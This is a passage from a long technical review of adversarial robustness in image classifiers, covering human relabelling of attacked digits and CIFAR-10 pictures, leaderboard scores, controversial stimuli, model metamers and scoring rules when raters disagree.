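A simpler approach is data augmentation, which randomly varies features that we know shouldn't affect the label, so that the network can't rely on them. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted, then perturbed. High robustness at large perturbation budgets became harder to reach, as it should if some of those pictures had changed class. The networks also agreed with people more often on relabelled digits, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed less often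 than an undefended network did.

### Does fixing one failure have to cause the other?

The tradeoff comes from defining robustness with a distance that doesn't match the oracle's judgments, though Tramèr and colleagues call it fundamental. A model identical to the oracle would have neither failure.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, proved a version of this for models that classify an item in a network, such as a paper in a web of citations, from its own properties and its links. They generated artificial networks from known probabilities, so they could calculate the most likely class of any item, even after an attacker had changed its links. Always choosing that class gives the best possible classifier, which they used as the oracle instead of human raters. They showed that if we measure both kinds of failure against this oracle, a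 model can be as robust as possible without losing any accuracy.

The tested models sometimes kept their prediction after the most likely class had changed. In one setting, where links mattered much more than the item's own properties, this accounted for 30.3% of a standard model's measured robustness. A stronger attack reduced the share to 11.4%. An ordinary robustness score can therefore include invariance failures, and their measured share depends on the attack.

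In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to train digit classifiers against both failures. They used the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues to make 500 altered digits and asked ten people to label them. They then tested the classifiers on 100 handmade pictures from the earlier study.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks, largest change 0.3 | Handmade pictures, agreement with people |
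|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then altered digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows confirm the tradeoff with a single network design. Training on the altered digits afterwards didn't solve it, because the network lost much of its robustness to ordinary attacks. Training on both kinds at once gave the best compromise, though another network scored higher on each test. The results also fluctuated during training. At one point the scores were 87% and 76%, but picking the best moment after seeing the test results overstates the network's performance.

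The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used labels assigned by the algorithm, the standard network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. A person has to check whether each attack has worked, because the algorithm can't detect this. Checking 500 digits is manageable, but adversarial training on photographs produces new altered pictures at every step.

With text, it's easier to guess which changes alter the label. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) replaced words with synonyms, which should usually preserve the label, or one word with its antonym, which should usually change it. For example, the language model BERT still judged two questions to be duplicates after an attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them.

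On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, robust training reduced the success of synonym attacks on BERT from 36% to 11%, but raised the success of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. Training on both kinds of change lowered both rates compared with normal training, to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms. The antonym rates are accurate only if the antonym changed the correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes doesn't. In those cases the assumed new label is wrong, just as an inherited label can be, and a model that keeps its answer is right.

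### Are digits a special case?

Digits are unusually easy to turn into one another, sometimes with a single stroke, and a budget of 0.4 is about 25 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The problem may therefore disappear with photographs and ordinary budgets.

Tramèr and colleagues reply with photographs in which the object is small. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of Euclidean length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one of length 22. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible, so a Euclidean budget that allows such noise also allows the new object. But both changes are about three times as long as the ImageNet leaderboard's budget permits, so they support the general argument but don't show that the leaderboard has the problem.

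They also cite studies that limit how much any pixel can change. In one, a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class. In another, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. Meanwhile, some researchers had tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of 32/255.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examines budgets between the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and these larger ones. At 16/255, some attacked pictures had partly changed class. One frog had begun to look like a deer, but standard adversarial training still used the label "frog". Doubling the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by between 5 and 16 percentage points for four training methods. Conflicting labels may be part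 of the reason, but a larger budget makes the task harder even if every label stays correct.

They also found that low-contrast pictures tend to change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, which makes sense because a smaller change can erase a faint outline. A single budget for a whole test set can therefore be too large for some pictures and needlessly small for others. Their evidence here is example pictures, not ratings from a panel.

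Addepalli and colleagues changed the training so that it no longer always used the original label as the target. For some strongly attacked pictures, the target is a mixture of the network's predictions for the original and for an even more strongly altered version. For others, the attack has to avoid visible changes, as judged by a measure of perceptual similarity, and the target is the network's prediction for the original. The resulting network was about as accurate on unaltered pictures as the best earlier method they compared it with, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 50.9%, against 49.9%. The gain is small, but it suggests that relaxing the original label for doubtful pictures needn't reduce robustness elsewhere.

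In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to change ImageNet images without changing a network's answer. They started with a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards one of a terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would have affected the network's confidence in "goose". People would call the final picture a dog, but the network confidently called it a goose.

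As with the pictures from 2018, the end point is also an ordinary adversarial example if we start from the terrier. The root-mean-square difference between such pictures and the target photograph was only about 2 brightness steps per value for a standard ResNet-50. It was about 7 steps for a robust ResNet-50, which was therefore harder to fool in this way.

The network also answered "goose" for all the blends along the straight line from the goose to the altered terrier, although people would stop seeing a goose somewhere on that line, as they would in the cat-to-dog blend described earlier. Balasubramanian and colleagues also blended the original with two altered targets at a time. Average confidence in the original class was 0.56 for the standard network and 0.83 for the robust one, even though the robust network was less confident about the original photographs. This fits the results for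 digits. Two transformer networks gave a less clear result, and all of these changes are far larger than any usual budget.

The nine-button experiment helps explain why the problem is harder to find in photographs. In it, robust ImageNet networks stop giving the original label after about half the change that people need, so they usually change their answer too early, which is a sensitivity failure. Tramèr and colleagues likewise argue that the tradeoff isn't apparent yet on complex pictures because nobody can train networks robust enough to show it. A network trained to keep answering "dog" up to a change of length 30 would have an excellent robustness score but would disagree with most people about the pictures they now call crabs.

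Digits are special mainly because researchers achieved robustness to large changes on them first. The evidence from photographs shows that label changes fit inside some budgets that researchers have trained for, but it doesn't yet show that today's ImageNet networks make many invariance failures within the standard budget. Researchers would need to ask people about individual pictures to find out whether label changes already occur within the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

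### When the picture no longer shows anything

An attacker can also produce a picture that people cannot label. The attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, from July 2026, keeps a picture at least a set distance from the original while raising the network's confidence in the original label. On CIFAR-10, the network gave every picture its original label, with almost complete confidence, at every distance tested. Five people judged the same kind of pictures.

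| Euclidean length of the change | People name the original label | People answer "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% |
| 12 | 9% | 78% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% |

This is a small pilot, with only 12 judgements in the last row, but the fall is too large to be due to chance. The usual Euclidean budget for these pictures is 0.5, so these changes are far larger than usual. People did about as badly with random noise of length 16, naming the original label 5% of the time.

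Most of the pictures in the last rows aren't invariance failures as Tramèr and colleagues define them, because the oracle's answer has changed to "no label" rather than to another class. A classifier with only ten classes can't give that answer, but that limit does less to justify its near-certainty.

The attack uses the original label to shape a perturbation that supports it, so the network may be responding to what the attacker added. Its answer therefore doesn't show that it can still detect the original object through the noise. Part of the added signal also affected a second network, which gave the original label for 49% of the pictures at length 16, compared with 15% for random noise.

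The usual safeguards didn't help. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the pictures. A detector that compared the network's internal activity with its activity on ordinary pictures flagged all of them at first, but none once the attack took the detector into account. An adversarially trained network, with 45% accuracy against ordinary attacks, also kept the original label every time.

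## Do robustness scores measure agreement with people?

Robust accuracy also measures agreement with people if they still see the original picture's label in the attacked version. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and found hundreds of attacked pictures in which people no longer saw the original label.

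### A score that levels off near 90%

The team trained a network that gives the right label to 93.68% of clean test pictures and to 73.71% under AutoAttack. They wanted to know why the second figure was still so low after years of work on a dataset with only ten classes. Perhaps the networks were too small or had seen too few pictures, so the team carried out 238 training runs with networks and datasets of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

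loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures, which came from image generators. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E is left. For an ideal generator, whose pictures match the real ones statistically, the fitted value of E was 0.48. Accuracy fell along nearly a straight line as the loss rose, so this loss corresponds to

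accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90

By this estimate, robust accuracy levels off near 90% however large the network is. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

The 90% figure is a long extrapolation from networks that reach 74% at best. For one of the best generators the team had, E is 0.56, and the same line gives 84%. A second version of the formula puts E at 0.52 even for an ideal generator, which gives 87%. All the runs also used the same family of network designs. The evidence for some limit below 100% is fairly good, but the value of that limit is uncertain.

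### Relabelling what the network missed

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer showed their inherited label. The network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. The three people worked at their own pace over several days and also labelled the clean versions.

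On average, the people gave the inherited label to about 1,675 of the attacked pictures, or 64%. They didn't look at the other 7,371, so the team assumed that people would get all of those right:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

This figure is an upper estimate, and it would fall to about 88% if people misread just 3% of the 7,371 images. Both it and the predicted limit of 90% could easily be a few points lower, so their closeness is weaker evidence for either number than it seems.

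The attack also didn't cause all of the 954 mistakes that an average rater made. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions. If they mean percentage points, people got 89% of the clean versions right; if they mean a proportion, 85%. People would therefore have made 300 to 400 mistakes without any attack. The attack accounts for about 6 of the 9.5 percentage points between people's accuracy and a perfect score.

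The network's 2,629 failures include 632 pictures that it misclassified before the attack, which correspond to its clean accuracy of 93.68%.

### Pictures that had stopped showing their label

The team then sorted the 2,629 pictures, counting a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the inherited label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 were valid and 727 were invalid.

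About 39% of the invalid pictures, or roughly 284, clearly showed the wrong class. The team called these deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people gave them the same wrong label. Examples include a cat that now looks like a bird and a horse that now looks like a dog. The other invalid pictures were ambiguous, with no clear object. As in the nine-button experiment, the attack on a robust network sometimes produced a new object, but here it did so within the budget that the CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses.

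The usual score counts the network's answers on the deceptive pictures as wrong, even though most people gave the same answers. To fix this, the team removed all 727 invalid pictures from the test.

| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371 right, 73.71% | 7,371 of 9,273 right, 79.49% |
| Average person, upper estimate | 9,046 right, 90.46% | 8,945 of 9,273 right, 96.46% |

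Removing the 727 invalid pictures had to raise the human score, because the raters' own answers decided which pictures were invalid. People gave those pictures the inherited label only about 14% of the time, slightly above chance. So the resulting human score of 96.46% doesn't confirm that the sorting was right.

The network's score also had to rise because the team removed pictures only from its failures. People might no longer see the inherited label in some of the 7,371 successes. In those cases the network's answer would be an invariance failure that the test counts as correct. The certified digit network described earlier made many such errors. They may be much rarer for CIFAR-10 at this budget, but nobody has checked. A fair correction would have people label all 10,000 attacked pictures, including the ones the network got right.

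Removing the deceptive pictures also discards cases where we know what people saw. If we instead gave those 284 pictures the label that most people chose, the network would get 7,655 of 9,557 right, or 80.1%, compared with 79.49% when they are removed. This difference is small, so the choice between removing and relabelling matters less here than the pictures nobody looked at.

### Could other raters change the count?

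With only three human raters, one who is unusually careful or careless can shift the count a lot. All three belonged to the team, knew the dataset and knew the pictures had been attacked. Someone who suspects that an apparent dog began as a horse may answer "horse", which would make the picture seem more valid than an ordinary viewer would find it.

The sorting rule is lenient in the same direction. A picture counts as valid if one person confidently gives the inherited label, even if the other two confidently see something else. If four raters guessed among ten classes, two or more would pick the inherited label about 5% of the time. However, the rule doesn't use the clean version, so some of the 727 pictures may have been unrecognisable before the attack, which would make the count too high. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small, and they put a subset online as a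 quiz so that others could add their judgements.

A bigger difficulty is that the attack targeted the network, not the raters. The network's 73.71% is its accuracy on the worst pictures AutoAttack could find for it, while the human 90.46% is people's accuracy on pictures made to fool the network. GPT-4 got 1,160 of the 2,629 pictures right, which the same calculation turns into 85.31%, well above the network's score. But the team warns that this doesn't mean GPT-4 is more robust, because nobody had attacked it. Likewise, we don't know people's robust accuracy, because we can't compute the worst picture for a person within the budget.

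For the same reason, the invalid pictures are specific to this network. An attack on a different network would produce different pictures, and the nine-button experiment suggests that more robust networks may yield more invalid ones. Deleting the same 727 pictures from every network's test therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

The study also found that training can use doubtful labels. In one example, the weaker attack used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the image would keep the label "horse". The team didn't count how often this happens.

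Even so, three people who knew the dataset and could take their time, together with GPT-4, failed to find the label inherited from the original in 727 pictures, and many of the altered pictures show another animal. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore understates how often the best network agrees with people on the pictures counted as its errors. We don't know whether it understates agreement across the whole test set.

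### The leaderboard has kept its labels

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked this network first for CIFAR-10, at 73.71%. The second-place network scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, but another attack lowered its best known robust accuracy to 73.10%. The leaderboard shows clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, but not accuracy on valid pictures, so the 79.49% doesn't appear. According to Bunzel, the 98 robust networks on this list date from 2018 to 2024, and the leaderboard scores them on the standard test set.

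Keeping the old labels avoids the cost of hiring raters for every new network, and the score doesn't depend on who the raters are.

### Hiring and screening raters

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) shows how to collect such judgements from people outside the research team. It tested a different kind of attack, with no set limit on how much the pixels can change. These attacks might recolour a wall or redraw part of a photograph with an image generator. Their creators usually claim that people won't notice the change, and the study aimed to provide a reliable way to check.

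The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research, at a base rate of £9 an hour. Prolific let them select fluent English speakers who had reported normal colour vision, without telling applicants about these requirements. Participants then had to read five colour-vision plates correctly and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, with six attention checks mixed in. Some checks showed an obviously damaged picture, and others contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two checks.

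In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 participants provided usable ratings after screening. Of the others, 17 failed the colour-vision test although they had told Prolific that they weren't colour-blind. Some of these 17 may have been inattentive, because many participants failed to choose "I don't see a digit" when they should have.

Participants rated each picture from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as unnoticed only if they had evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures were within 0.2 points of each other. Finding no significant difference wasn't enough, because a small study might miss one. Across 346 people and six attacks, real photographs averaged 0.87 and attacked ones −1.26. No attack met the requirement, and the least noticeable one had a gap of 1.1 points.

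The team also asked whether pictures that fool more networks are better at fooling people. For each attacked picture, they counted how many of four other networks misclassified it and compared that count with the picture's average rating. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that pictures that fooled more networks always looked more real, and 0 would mean no consistent relation. The correlations for the six attacks ranged from −0.16 to 0.08.

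Most pictures had only a few ratings, which makes the ratings noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. But two of the attacks had about nine or ten ratings per picture, and their correlations were also close to zero (0.06 and −0.06). So noise probably isn't the only reason these two abilities appear largely unrelated.

Here, "fooling people" refers only to whether a picture looked altered, because participants never said what it showed. A person may notice a lizard's altered colour and still see a lizard, while a horse changed into a convincing dog may look unaltered. We therefore can't use these ratings to estimate how many attacked pictures are invalid, and they don't contradict the 2018 finding that perturbations made for ten networks can shift people's answers.

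The study is more useful as an example of how to recruit raters. Paying 50 people to rate 100 pictures each cost about £215, including payments to people who failed the checks. If naming a picture takes about as long as rating one, collecting ten judgements for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 attacked pictures would take 1,000 people and cost about £4,300. That is affordable for one network but not for a whole leaderboard.

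Using an AI model instead of human raters is much cheaper, but the model can miss many adversarial pictures. In the study, GPT-4o recognised 96% of the real photographs as real but flagged only 29% of the pictures from the least noticeable attack. An AI rater could also share some of the tested network's weaknesses when judging the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to compare their answers with people's.

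### Pictures built to split two networks

Attacked photographs measure only part of a network's agreement with people, because they all lie close to pictures that already have a clear label. Controversial stimuli test networks farther from those pictures. To make them, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, adjusted a picture's pixels until two networks confidently gave it different labels. They did this for networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The two networks can't both be right, so people's answers show which one is closer to human judgement.

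On ordinary digits, the networks matched people's judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.92 for a standard network and 0.89 for two robust ones. On the controversial digits, the correlation fell to 0.43 for the standard network, 0.46 for a robust network trained against changes limited at each pixel, and 0.57 for one trained against changes of limited Euclidean length. So robust training brought one network noticeably closer to people but barely helped the other.

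When this method compared a standard network with a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust network. When it compared two robust networks, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images it produced. Confidently labelling an unrecognisable pattern is a flaw, but we can learn little from it about where a network draws the line between, say, a lion and a dog.

The controversial stimuli described earlier from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the November 2026 study by Itay Reznik and colleagues, avoid this problem because they came from an image generator. The generator turns a list of numbers into a picture that usually contains something like an object. For two networks and two classes, A and B, the search looked for a picture x that made this product as large as possible:

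P₁(A | x) · P₂(B | x)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The product is close to 1 only if the first network is almost certain of A and the second is almost certain of B. The search tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds.

The researchers used four robust ImageNet networks, which form six pairs, and eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. There are 56 ways to assign two different classes to the two networks in a pair. With three pictures for each combination, there were 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures. Ten people judged each picture and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

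### Why the four networks average 50%

The networks' average agreement with people had to be about 50% however good the networks were, so the four networks' scores of between 48.6% and 51.3% don't show that they performed poorly.

Suppose one network labels a picture "lion" and the other labels it "race car". A person must choose one of the two labels, so each answer matches exactly one network. The two agreement rates over the 168 pictures for each pair therefore add to 100%. Every network appears in three of the six pairs, so the average over all four networks is 50%, which is also the average of the four published figures.

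Four networks that agreed with people on nearly everything would also average 50% on this test, because it includes only pictures on which the networks disagree with each other. The average doesn't measure how common such pictures are. The networks also had to split the matches between them on the pictures for which all ten people gave the same answer, and agreement there ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%.

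The design does allow one network to do much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences followed one of the four networks, with realistic disagreement between individuals. That network reached 85.5% to 87.9%, even on pictures built to make it disagree with another network, while the other three averaged about 38%. With real participants, the split within each pair was never more uneven than 57.9% to 42.1%, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. So the test shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the others, but it can't show how close they are overall.

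The researchers also compared the strength of each network's preference with how certain people were, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect correspondence. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, which is weak but above chance. The two transformers' scores weren't reliably above zero.

### Agreement between people as a ceiling

To judge a network's agreement with people, we need to know how much agreement is possible. If eight of ten people call a picture a lion and two call it a dog, a network that gives a single answer can match at most 80% of theirs, by answering "lion". Agreement between people therefore limits how closely any such network can agree with them.

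The researchers estimated this ceiling by predicting each person's answer from the majority of the other nine people who saw the picture. Since these predictions were correct at least 85% of the time, disagreements between people can't explain the networks' results.

The fairest evidence comes from the 17 other robust networks, all from the ImageNet leaderboard. They had no part in making or choosing the pictures, so their agreement rates didn't have to average 50%.

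| Comparison on the same 1,008 pictures | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |
| One of the 17 networks and one person | 67.3% |
| Two people | 81.3% |
| One person and the majority of the other nine | 85.9% |

Even the best of the 17 networks reached only 73.2% agreement with people, where guessing would give 50%. Across the networks, agreement with people was 17 points above chance, compared with 31 points for people's agreement with each other. The networks also agreed with each other no more than they agreed with people, so they don't share an alternative to human categories.

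This comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. The search looked for pictures that robust networks disagree on, and the 17 networks were trained similarly to the four used in the search, so they may share some of the same weaknesses. Nobody searched for pictures that people disagree on. If we could target an individual's vision in the same way, two people might also agree less often. The result is good evidence that some of the robust networks' boundaries between categories differ from people's, but the 67% figure doesn't measure how often they agree with people on ordinary photographs.

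The 17 networks' robustness scores, measured as accuracy under a strong attack, ranged from 42% to 64%. Agreement with people was not reliably related to this score, to clean accuracy, or to network size, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.15. With only 17 networks, a correlation needs to be nearly 0.5 to stand out from chance, so a moderate relation could still exist. But on present evidence, we can't use a network's place on the leaderboard to predict how well it will match people on pictures like these.

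### The same direction, a different boundary

Attacks on robust networks can change what people see even if those networks categorise pictures differently from people. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that pictures lie on a scale from 0 (cat) to 1 (dog). All the cat photographs lie between 0 and 0.1, all the dog photographs lie between 0.9 and 1, and the attacker may move a picture by 0.1.

An attacked cat can then reach at most 0.2, and an attacked dog can't go below 0.8. A network that switches from "cat" to "dog" anywhere between those points has perfect robust accuracy. Suppose one network switches at 0.3, another at 0.7, and people at 0.5. If we push a cat photograph far enough towards 1, both networks and people will call it a dog. An attack computed on either network works on people because all three respond to the same direction of change.

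But the two networks label every picture between 0.3 and 0.7 differently. At 0.4, people say "cat", which matches the network that switches at 0.7. At 0.6, they say "dog", which matches the other network. Across this range, each network matches people half the time. A search for controversial stimuli finds exactly these pictures, but a robustness test never reaches them.

Real pictures can vary in thousands of directions, which leaves far more room for boundaries to differ. Reznik and colleagues give essentially this explanation. Robust training specifies the answer within the budget around each training photograph but does not directly constrain it for the pictures in between. The explanation also fits the nine-button experiment, in which people kept the original label for longer than a robust network did.

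Model metamers, which are pictures that a network treats as equivalent though people don't, provide separate evidence. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, by Feather and colleagues (2023), describes pictures adjusted until they produced the same activity at a chosen layer of a network as an ordinary picture did. People then tried to sort these pictures into 16 classes. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Adversarial training helped more than the other remedies tested, though a gap between networks and people remained.

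A robustness score can't detect this failure because it drops only when a network changes its answer. When people don't recognise one network's metamers, other networks tend not to either, which suggests that much of what each network ignores is specific to that network.

If so, requiring several networks to respond the same way should help. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tried this by switching to a different network every few steps while building each picture. Deep-layer metamers from single networks were still unrecognisable, but those built using several could look natural and recognisable.

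A different kind of training might also place the boundaries better. Most classifiers are discriminative, which means they learn only to tell the classes apart. A generative classifier also learns what pictures of each class look like, which gives it some guidance on pictures that lie between the classes. In experiments by Golan and colleagues, generative classifiers and mixtures of the two types predicted people's answers better than purely discriminative networks did. A Columbia University interview about the study suggests that human vision combines both approaches, with a fast first guess and a slower process that draws on knowledge of how things look. The experiments used digits and CIFAR-10, so we don't yet know whether generative classifiers would also match people's boundaries on ImageNet.

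## How should a model be scored when people disagree about the image?

Most scoring methods combine people's answers into a single label. If six people in ten see a cat and four see a dog, the label is "cat", and a network that outputs "dog" scores no better than one that outputs "truck". Whether this is fair depends on why people disagree.

### Why people disagree

People may disagree because the picture is unclear. A tiny CIFAR-10 photograph of a deer can look just as much like a horse. In other cases several labels are right. For example, a photograph of an airliner also shows a wing. People can also see the same thing but apply different norms to it, as when they decide whether a comment is abusive. Such norms would matter for a classifier that had to decide whether a photograph was too violent to publish, though they hardly matter for telling cats from dogs.

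| Reason for disagreement | Does a longer look help? | Do more raters help? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear picture | Only if the missing detail is there to find | They outvote careless slips and measure the split | A sharper picture or a record of the scene |
| Several right labels | No, people may notice even more labels | They show which labels people accept | Letting people give more than one label |
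| Different norms | Rarely | They show how common each view is | Choosing a rule, or choosing whose view counts |

Asking more people mainly tells us which answer is more common. Suppose 60% of all viewers would call a picture a dog and 40% would call it a cat. If we ask five of them at random, the majority will say "cat" about 32% of the time. If we ask 51, that happens only about 7% of the time, but 40% of all viewers would still call it a cat.

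More raters help when the disagreement comes from carelessness. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared three sets of labels from paid annotators with CIFAR-10's own labels. Each set matched them for about 82% of the pictures, and the majority label matched for 91%. If the annotators' mistakes had been independent, at least two of the three would have been right about 92% of the time, so many of the mistakes were probably individual slips.

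### When the network's answer is also right

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many show several things. Its creators searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked workers to confirm that each picture contained it, but not to identify anything else in the picture.

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed each ordinary photograph that a ResNet-101 had misclassified to five workers and asked whether the network's answer was relevant to the image. For 40% of the supposed mistakes, all five said yes. Counting an answer as correct if at least four of the five accepted it lowered the network's error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%.

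They then attacked photographs from 20 classes, which cut the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. The workers accepted 22.01% of the network's answers on the attacked images. Under the stricter four-out-of-five rule, the error rate fell from 92.04% to 76.78%. In one example, the attack changed the network's answer for a jeep with a red cross on it from one defensible label to another, "ambulance".

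Most of the attack's successes were still real errors. The four-out-of-five rule reclassified about 58% of the mistakes on ordinary photographs as acceptable, but only about 17% of those on attacked ones.

The question also made answers easier to accept, because a class can be relevant to a picture without being the best name for it. When the workers saw only the parts of the image that had most influenced the network, they accepted 30.80% of its answers on the attacked images instead of 22.01%. The network's answers were the same in both tests, so the acceptance rate depends partly on how the researchers present the picture.

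### Training on the whole split

When a picture is unclear, one can keep everyone's answers instead of choosing one label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 for each. The raters chose among the ten classes with no time limit, but were asked to be quick as well as accurate. At $1.50 for 200 pictures, the judgements cost less than $4,000 in total. Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the pictures, so a later study could save money by asking many people only about those.

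The team then trained networks to predict the human label distribution. The loss for a picture x was

loss = −Σ over classes c of p_people(c | x) · log p_network(c | x)

Suppose people split 60/40 between cat and dog. Measured against that split, a network that also gives 60/40 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.67, the lowest possible, and one that is 99% sure of "cat" has a loss of 1.85. Ordinary training with the single label "cat" reverses the ranking, with a loss of 0.01 for the 99% network and 0.51 for the 60/40 network.

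Training on the human distributions raised average accuracy across eight network designs from 83.5% to 84.5% on new CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set chosen to be less familiar, which included zebras labeled "horse". It also made the networks better at predicting how people disagreed. For the VGG design, the loss against people's answers on new pictures was 0.54 after extra training on ordinary labels and 0.34 after the same training on human distributions. Training with the same average distribution for every picture in a class gave a loss of 0.42, so part of the gain came from using people's answers to each individual picture.

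The gain in robustness was much smaller. Against the single-step gradient attack, average accuracy rose from about 21% to 25%, and three of the eight designs did not improve. Projected gradient descent, the stronger attack, reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on ordinary labels and 1% for those trained on human distributions.

Peterson and colleagues conclude that the networks were harder to attack because their loss rose more slowly under the strong attack and levelled off sooner. But a network that has learned to spread its probability over several classes has a lower loss whenever it is wrong. The networks' accuracy was 1%, so they made hardly any fewer mistakes, although they were less confident in them. The people had also judged only the unaltered pictures, and the test scored each attacked picture by the label of its original. We therefore don't know whether the attacks changed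 how people would divide between the labels.

### Images made to divide two people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested whether people's disagreement about unclear pictures is random. If it is, everyone is equally likely to see the less common answer, and nobody can predict who will. The researchers used an image generator to make handwritten digits that either left one network undecided between two answers or made two networks confidently disagree. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people to 19,943 images.

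People had no time limit, yet they gave more than one answer to over half of the images. For about 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one or both of the intended digits. The team counted an image as a success if each digit also got at least 10% of the answers. That threshold is low, because with about six answers per image, one person's careless answer can be enough to meet it.

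Wei and colleagues provide better evidence by retraining a network on each person's answers. The retrained networks predicted those people's other choices about 5 percentage points better than a network trained on everyone's answers, with improvement for 241 of the 246 people. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from stable differences between people, which would remain even if they looked at the image for longer or more people were asked.

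Finally, the team tried to make images that two particular people would label differently. In the laboratory, 18 people each labelled about 500 digits, and the researchers trained a network on each person's answers. For each of 18 pairs of these people, they then generated about 180 new digits that one person's network classified as, say, a 3 and the other's as a 5.

The two people split between the intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than they had on the earlier images. When they split, each saw the digit meant for them about 12 percentage points more often. The earlier images weren't made for either person, so this should have happened in about half of the splits before, and would have happened in roughly 62% afterwards. The images can therefore influence which person sees which digit, but only weakly, and doing so is much harder than making a digit that divides people.

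### One picture under several scoring rules

Suppose people split 60/40 between "cat" and "dog" on a photograph, and an attack changes the split to 40/60. Before the attack, a network's probabilities match the human split exactly. Afterwards, it gives "cat" 10% and "dog" 90%.

The network's answer of "dog" is wrong under the inherited label, "cat", but right under a majority vote on the attacked picture. Tramèr and colleagues asked people to relabel altered digits and accepted a new label only if at least 70% of the raters agreed on it. A test that scored only pictures with that much agreement would exclude this one. We could also accept any label that at least a fifth of the raters chose, which would make both "cat" and "dog" right.

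The remaining option is to measure how far the network's probabilities are from the human label distribution. A common measure is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

distance = ½ · ( |0.10 − 0.40| + |0.90 − 0.60| ) = 0.3

A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the maximum. It helps to compare this network with one that the attack doesn't affect and one that shifts exactly as people do.

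| Network's answer after the attack | Inherited label | Majority vote | 70% rule | Any accepted label | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 60%, dog 40% | Right | Wrong | Unscored | Right | 0.2 |
| Cat 40%, dog 60% | Wrong | Right | Unscored | Right | 0 |
| Cat 10%, dog 90% | Wrong | Right | Unscored | Right | 0.3 |

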